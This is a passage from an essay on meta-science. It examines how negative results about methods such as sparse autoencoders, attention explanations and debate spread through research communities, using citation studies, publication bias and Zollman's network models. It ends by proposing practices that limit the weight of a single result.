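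Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and they have mostly found little effect on citations. For *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 scientists with an average of about 15,000 followers. Each scientist posted about ten randomly chosen papers from a journal in their field, and each chosen paper had four controls from the same month. On the day of the post, people downloaded the chosen papers 3.9 times as often as the controls. Three years later, the chosen papers had 7% more citations than the controls in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

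Two smaller trials had similar results. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* assigned 177 articles at random and found no significant effect on citations, visits or downloads after two years. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, with 162 articles, found more online attention but no more citations. However, Branch and colleagues report that 24 papers in a headache journal that received a full publicity campaign gained between 11% and 19% more citations, depending on the database.

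None of these trials involved machine learning, where the effect may be greater because research moves faster and the biggest accounts have far larger audiences. Still, the evidence doesn't support the claim that sharing doubles a paper's citations, and the matched comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing.

Citations may also be the wrong measure of how far a negative verdict spreads. In the experiment by Branch and colleagues, the chosen papers attracted about twice as many posts as the controls over three years, but citations hardly differed between the two groups. A researcher who drops a method after seeing a post about a disappointing result has no reason to cite anything. Publicity could therefore spread a verdict without affecting citation counts, but none of these studies tested that or compared the publicity for a negative result with the publicity for its reply.

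### Conditional claims are harder to repeat

A negative result is easy to shorten to "it fails", but a reply is usually true only under some condition, which makes it harder to shorten. For example, steering with sparse autoencoders works fairly well if researchers pick features by their effect on the output, and a chain of thought is informative if the task is too hard for the model to do without one. Anyone who passes on such a reply has to remember the condition, and the listener has to work out whether it holds for their own project.

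Careless shortening exaggerates both positive and negative claims, but the hot stove effect makes the negative exaggerations less likely to be corrected. Someone who hears that "SAEs steer well" and tries it with a randomly chosen feature will quickly be disappointed, whereas someone who hears that "SAEs don't work" is unlikely to try them and find out that the claim is overstated.

This argument rests on a handful of cases, and researchers have not measured the effect in AI. Retelling can clearly distort a simple number, though. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wrote that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less", meaning 153 fewer citations. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the phrase. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* then reported that non-replicable papers are cited "up to 300 times more often". For a paper with 200 citations, 153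 more makes 353, while 153 times as many would be 30,600. Three years after the press release, Gelman wrote that a ratio such as 1.5 or 2 would have been a better way to report the result.

This exaggeration began with an ambiguous sentence in the original paper, much as some of the broad claims about attention began with Jain and Wallace's abstract. It shows that precise wording tends to get lost, which harms replies more than the claims they answer. It isn't evidence that negative claims spread more easily, because it made a positive finding sound stronger.

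### Little reward for writing a reply

Replies and replications take time that researchers could spend on new work, and journals have often been reluctant to publish them. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* reviews the evidence. Replications made up 1% of published studies in the 100 psychology journals with the highest impact. A survey found reluctance to publish negative results among 79 past and present editors in the social and behavioural sciences. In another survey, 54% of reviewers preferred studies with new findings.

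Experts may also decide that a reply would do more harm than good. Southern Fried Science, a marine biology blog, discussed a flawed paper that most of the qualified scientists had chosen not to answer. The blogger's impression, which was not based on a survey, was that some were too busy with paid projects and others feared that a rebuttal would raise the paper's citation count and make it look more widely accepted.

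Being associated with a discredited subject may even harm a scientist's career. The blog Overcoming Bias describes Arthur Diamond's study of polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out not to exist. Scientists who had written about polywater later received fewer citations than those who had not, whether they had argued for or against it. Diamond valued the loss at roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime and found no effect on whether they left university employment. The blogger doubted that writing against polywater had caused the loss, and the sum is too small to explain much on its own.

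Researchers who change their minds about their own results seldom announce it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collected statements from 13 psychologists who had lost confidence in a finding they had published. An accompanying survey suggested that such doubts are common among scientists but rarely become public. AI researchers can easily share theirs in forum comments. Beth Barnes expressed doubts about her obfuscated-arguments result in a comment added years later under a different post, but people who know the original post only by reputation won't read that comment.

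No comparable study covers the rewards for replies in AI. The reply to *Attention is not Explanation* is well cited, which shows that answering a famous paper can earn citations. If that is typical, researchers have good reason to answer prominent negative results but very little reason to answer a verdict that spreads by word of mouth. Returning to an abandoned method is riskier, because it may take months and will most likely confirm what other researchers already believe.

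### Why would a negative paper spread at all?

Most of this evidence seems to suggest that negative papers, rather than positive ones, reach fewer people. The fisheries papers, the lung surgery studies and the unreplicated experiments all made positive claims that outlasted the criticism, while people ignored the negative papers. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, on the plastics chemical bisphenol A, found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times more likely to receive a citation than those reporting none. By this reasoning, a paper reporting that a method fails should get little attention, and the method should stay in use longer than it deserves.

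Publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, has the same effect. In the psychology project that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used, 97% of the original experiments had reported significant findings, but only 36% of the replications did. Suppose 100 laboratories test a method that fails, and each test is right 70% of the time, giving 70 negative results and 30 positive ones. If the laboratories publish 90% of the positive results and 30% of the negative ones, readers will see 27 positive papers and 21 negative ones, so most of the published papers will favour the method.

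The filter doesn't make an individual negative paper any more reliable. Readers would see 21 negative papers if the method didn't work and nine if it did, which is the same 7 to 3 ratio as for a single private test. But readers who know that negative results rarely appear may assume that many more are unpublished, and give the one they see too much weight.

AI research also has positive claims that survived contrary evidence, so a negative result has no automatic advantage. Many papers still treated chains of thought as a way to interpret a model two years after Turpin and colleagues' experiment. Work on debate also continued after the negative human studies.

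The citation studies also cannot show that positive claims have an advantage because they are positive, since there is almost no data on what happens when a first result is negative and a later one is positive. One scientist who had taken part in the psychology project commented under Gelman's post that later analyses usually leave out the few replications whose original result was not significant, including his team's successful one. Besides being positive, the originals in these studies came first, made a striking claim and often appeared in a prestigious journal, all of which can also be true of a negative paper.

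A negative result is most likely to have these advantages over later replies when people have adopted a method without much testing. Researchers were already using attention heatmaps as explanations when Jain and Wallace tested them, so their paper became the well-known result that later work had to answer. The negative finding was also more surprising than a positive one would have been. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence for interesting results, and a failure is interesting when a field is optimistic about a method.

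A negative result also gains credibility when it comes from people who wanted the method to succeed, as with Google DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders. The post did not have to pass through journals or conferences, which may be biased against negative results. A well-known laboratory, which acts as the better-informed first mover in the cascade model, can publish such a result on a forum the same day.

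Finally, the hot stove effect helps a negative verdict persist once people believe it. Citation counts capture almost none of this influence, because a researcher who abandons a method usually stops citing papers about it, including the negative ones.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), by Samuel Bowman, who later worked on the human studies of debate, gave reasons to avoid exaggerating the failures of language-processing systems. Judging by other fields, though, exaggerated success is probably more common. Most negative results are more likely to go unread than to start a cascade. The five cases were chosen because their negative results were prominent, so they cannot show how often a single failure turns a field against a method that works.

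## Practices that limit the weight of a single result

A field has to abandon methods that don't work, because researchers lack the time and money to pursue every idea. But anything that protects a good method from a misleading result also prolongs work on bad ones. In the worked example in the first section, about 16 of every 100 methods that researchers drop after two negative tests actually work. If researchers ran five more independent tests of each method and went by the majority of all seven results, they would rescue about eight of the 16 and revive two or three methods that don't work. More than 400 of the 500 extra tests would go to methods that don't work.

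Scientific communities can aim for what philosophers of science call "transient diversity", in which researchers pursue several approaches long enough to find the best one, then converge on it. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews models of how a community might achieve this. The model that started much of this work suggests that scientists can go wrong by sharing their results too widely.

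### How shared results can mislead a group

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers comparing an established treatment with a new one. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only C, who slightly favours the new one, and D, who clearly favours it, test it. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds (0.4/0.6).

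| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | After everyone shares results | If each knows only her own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If they share their results, all four end up below 0.5 and work on the old treatment. They then learn nothing about the new treatment, so they never discover their mistake. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If D had known only her own result, she would have run another test, with a 60% chance of a favourable outcome.

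In an information cascade, people go wrong because they see others' choices but not the evidence. Here, everyone sees all the evidence and interprets it correctly, but the early results determine whether anyone keeps testing, so reading the original papers would not prevent the error. This is the hot stove effect from the previous section, except that one bad result discourages the whole group.

Zollman then simulated small groups whose members started with random beliefs, running each set-up 10,000 times. When each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, the group found the better method more often than when everyone saw all the results, but it took longer. He also tested every possible network of three to six scientists. In the six-person networks, the share of possible links that were present predicted failure better than any other common measure of network structure.

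He compared the fully connected six-person network with the most reliable one to find out why. After disappointing results, four times as many scientists switched methods in the connected network. When only one scientist was still working on the new method, the connected network was almost three times as likely to have nobody working on that method in the next round. In a sparse network, a series of unlucky results reaches only a few people, and the others keep producing evidence. But good results also spread slowly, and if the old method is better, scientists in a sparse network take longer to give up on the new one.

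### How far the effect extends

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two methods almost identical success rates, 50% and 50.1%. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the sparse network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from a sparse network. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse network was right 100% of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected network was right 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20.

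Limiting communication helps only when learning is difficult because there are few researchers, little data per round and little difference between the methods. Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that it would be odd to share less data when data is scarce. They preferred having some researchers keep exploring unpopular options, or requiring a minimum amount of evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory.

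It is unclear whether AI research falls within this range. In AxBench, prompting beat steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by a margin large enough for researchers in any network to notice. But only a few groups tested SAE probes, and these often differed little from ordinary probes in performance. Rosenstock and colleagues cautioned that nobody knows which settings describe real scientific communities.

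The standard historical example of one negative result halting a line of research is also doubtful. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. Many philosophers and scientists have blamed his study for halting research into bacteria as a cause of ulcers until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that is the main cause. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. Attempts to replicate earlier bacterial studies had failed, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. According to Radomski and colleagues, the claim about Palmer's influence had spread without anyone properly documenting it.

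Experiments with people have produced mixed results on whether better-connected groups solve problems better. Wu and O'Connor describe one by Derex and Boyd in which fully connected teams of six missed the best technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to find them. But according to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), Mason and Watts found that better-connected groups did better even on complex problems. The same paper cites a study by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which intermittent communication could work better than constant communication because it gave people time to explore independently.

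The case for reducing communication is therefore weak, but the case for keeping some variety for a while is stronger because it holds in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders could maintain this variety by spending most of their money on the most promising approaches and a small part on less promising ones. Long grants could protect laboratories already working on an unpopular method, and a lottery could choose among sound proposals when experts disagree. These ideas come from models, not trials of funding policy. Researchers who take such grants are also less likely to make a discovery, so Wu and O'Connor think they may deserve compensation.

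### Stating scope, and separating the result from the decision

Authors can state the scope of a negative result next to the conclusion, ideally in the title, since many people read nothing else. The two negative studies of debate with human judges gave the number of turns and the task in their titles, and researchers went on to test other forms of debate. "Attention is not Explanation" named no model or task, and later surveys applied its finding to models it had not covered. The precise titles may have helped, but the cases differ in too many other ways to show that they did. Correcting a title later may achieve less, since two papers from 2026 still cite the random-network study of SAEs under its original, broader title.

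A clear statement of scope takes only a few words and makes a bad retelling easy to spot for anyone who checks the source. It can't prevent bad retellings, because people can drop even a clearly written qualification, as a newsletter did with Google DeepMind's post on SAEs.

The title of DeepMind's post announced both a result ("Negative Results") and a decision ("Deprioritising SAE Research"). A result, which is a signal in the cascade model, is evidence that anyone can use, while a decision to stop, which is a choice in the model, also depends on a team's skills, its other options and how long it has already spent on the method. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 LessWrong essay, warns that people who defer often infer someone's beliefs from their actions, and so adopt beliefs that person never held. A reader who hears that DeepMind deprioritised SAEs may assume that the team found them useless,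 though the team explicitly denied this.

Authors could report their measurements first, then explain separately what they will do next and which of their reasons might not apply to other teams. Readers would still be right to give that decision some weight, because people who have worked on a method for years know things that don't appear in their tables. People would probably still repeat the decision more often than the result, because a change of direction makes better news than a detection score.

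### Recording an independent view and admitting deference

Researchers can also write down their own view of a method before they read what others think. This could help in the worked example, where two researchers have dropped a method and the third has a positive test. From all three results, she puts the chance that the method works at 30%, so she drops it too. If she announces only her decision, nobody learns about her test. But if she adds that her own test alone would have put the chance at 70%, others can tell that the negative results lead by only one. The fourth researcher will then follow his own test, which ends the cascade.

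*Tools for deferring gracefully*, posted on LessWrong in November 2025, advises people who adjust a probability in light of others' opinions to share the unadjusted figure as well. The concern behind this advice has some experimental support. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) cites findings by Lorenz and colleagues that social influence can align people's errors and make a group less accurate. But an independent view adds information only if it is based on evidence. The doctoral student in the first section had not run a test, so she could have recorded only a guess.

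She could still have told the newcomer that she was repeating a colleague's claim. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests that people say when they are deferring, name the source, and explain what would make them stop trusting it. If two people pass on the same post without naming it, a listener may count it as two pieces of evidence. The outsider in the first section, who mistook twenty researchers' choices for twenty independent tests, would have avoided her error if eighteen of the researchers had said they were following the first two.

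Admitting deference can make someone look less knowledgeable, so the essay asks listeners to respect the admission. It ranks open deference below original work but well above deferring while pretending not to. These are one writer's untested suggestions, and the writer admits using them only "a bit".

Openness also doesn't produce new evidence. If everyone in a field openly defers to the same post, the field still has only that post to go on. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* saw less of a problem with deference, arguing that delegating beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes them more accurate, provided people delegate to mainstream thinkers. Another commenter proposed that researchers defer to others about what is worth investigating, but not about what is true. By that rule, a respected team's disappointment with a method would be a reason to examine the team's evidence before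 giving up on the method.

### Making replies cheaper and easier to find

Releasing code and data makes a result easier to check and any disagreement easier to interpret. If the AxBench team had released its sample of instructions, for example, Arad and colleagues could have checked whether different instructions explained the higher scores in their rerun.

Even when a result is easy to check, a reply may be slow to appear. Anyone with a computer could rebuild Zollman's model and test his claim that his ranking of the networks held for any settings, but ten years passed before Rosenstock and colleagues published a wider search, along with their own code. Shared materials can also spread a flaw across the studies that use them, a risk for the SAE studies that relied on Gemma Scope. A reply that reuses the original data can find mistakes in the analysis, but testing whether the conclusion holds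 elsewhere requires new data.

Linking a paper to its replies would help readers of the original who don't know that anyone has answered it. LessWrong already lists later posts that link to a given post. The list under *Dangers of deference* has 14 entries, including advice for alignment researchers and a post about animal welfare, but it doesn't show which entries disagree with the essay. A separate, prominent list of replies would be more useful, though evidence on retractions suggests that even this would have a limited effect. Wu and O'Connor note that authors often cite retracted papers approvingly long after the retraction, although many people in the field know about it. Links also wouldn't help people who heard the verdict in conversation and never open the original.

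In a retrospective review, a community reconsiders old work at a set time. In LessWrong's annual Review, users assess and vote on posts that are at least a year old. The delay allows time for replies, and the schedule means nobody has to start a dispute to get an old claim re-examined. But a single review after about a year would have missed the second reply to AxBench and Beth Barnes's later doubts about her post on obfuscated arguments. The Review covers forum posts, so it wouldn't include a conference paper such as "Attention is not Explanation". If most voters already share a mistaken verdict, their votes may also confirm it.

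The best evidence that such reviews help would be a case where one made a negative claim less credible. In the five cases, corrections came instead from new experiments, revised papers and comments on later posts.

### When caution discourages negative results

Several of these practices give authors more work. If journals, conferences or readers demand them only of negative results, fewer researchers will publish such results, which are already harder to publish than positive ones. In the previous section's example of publication bias, readers saw 27 positive papers and 21 negative ones about a method that fails. If extra demands halved the number of negative papers, only ten or eleven would remain, and the demands would mostly protect this failing method, although they were meant to protect good ones.

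Supporters of a method can also avoid giving it up by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Wu and O'Connor describe how the tobacco industry funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. A research group defending its favourite technique has much less at stake, but it can likewise argue that the question is still open. One safeguard is to agree in advance how many further tests a method will get and what results would end the work.

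Papers claiming that a method works should state their scope, release their data and link to their replies, just as papers reporting failures should. Researchers would then have no reason to keep quiet about a failure just because a success is easier to publish, and exaggerated claims of success would be less likely to provoke exaggerated negative verdicts later.
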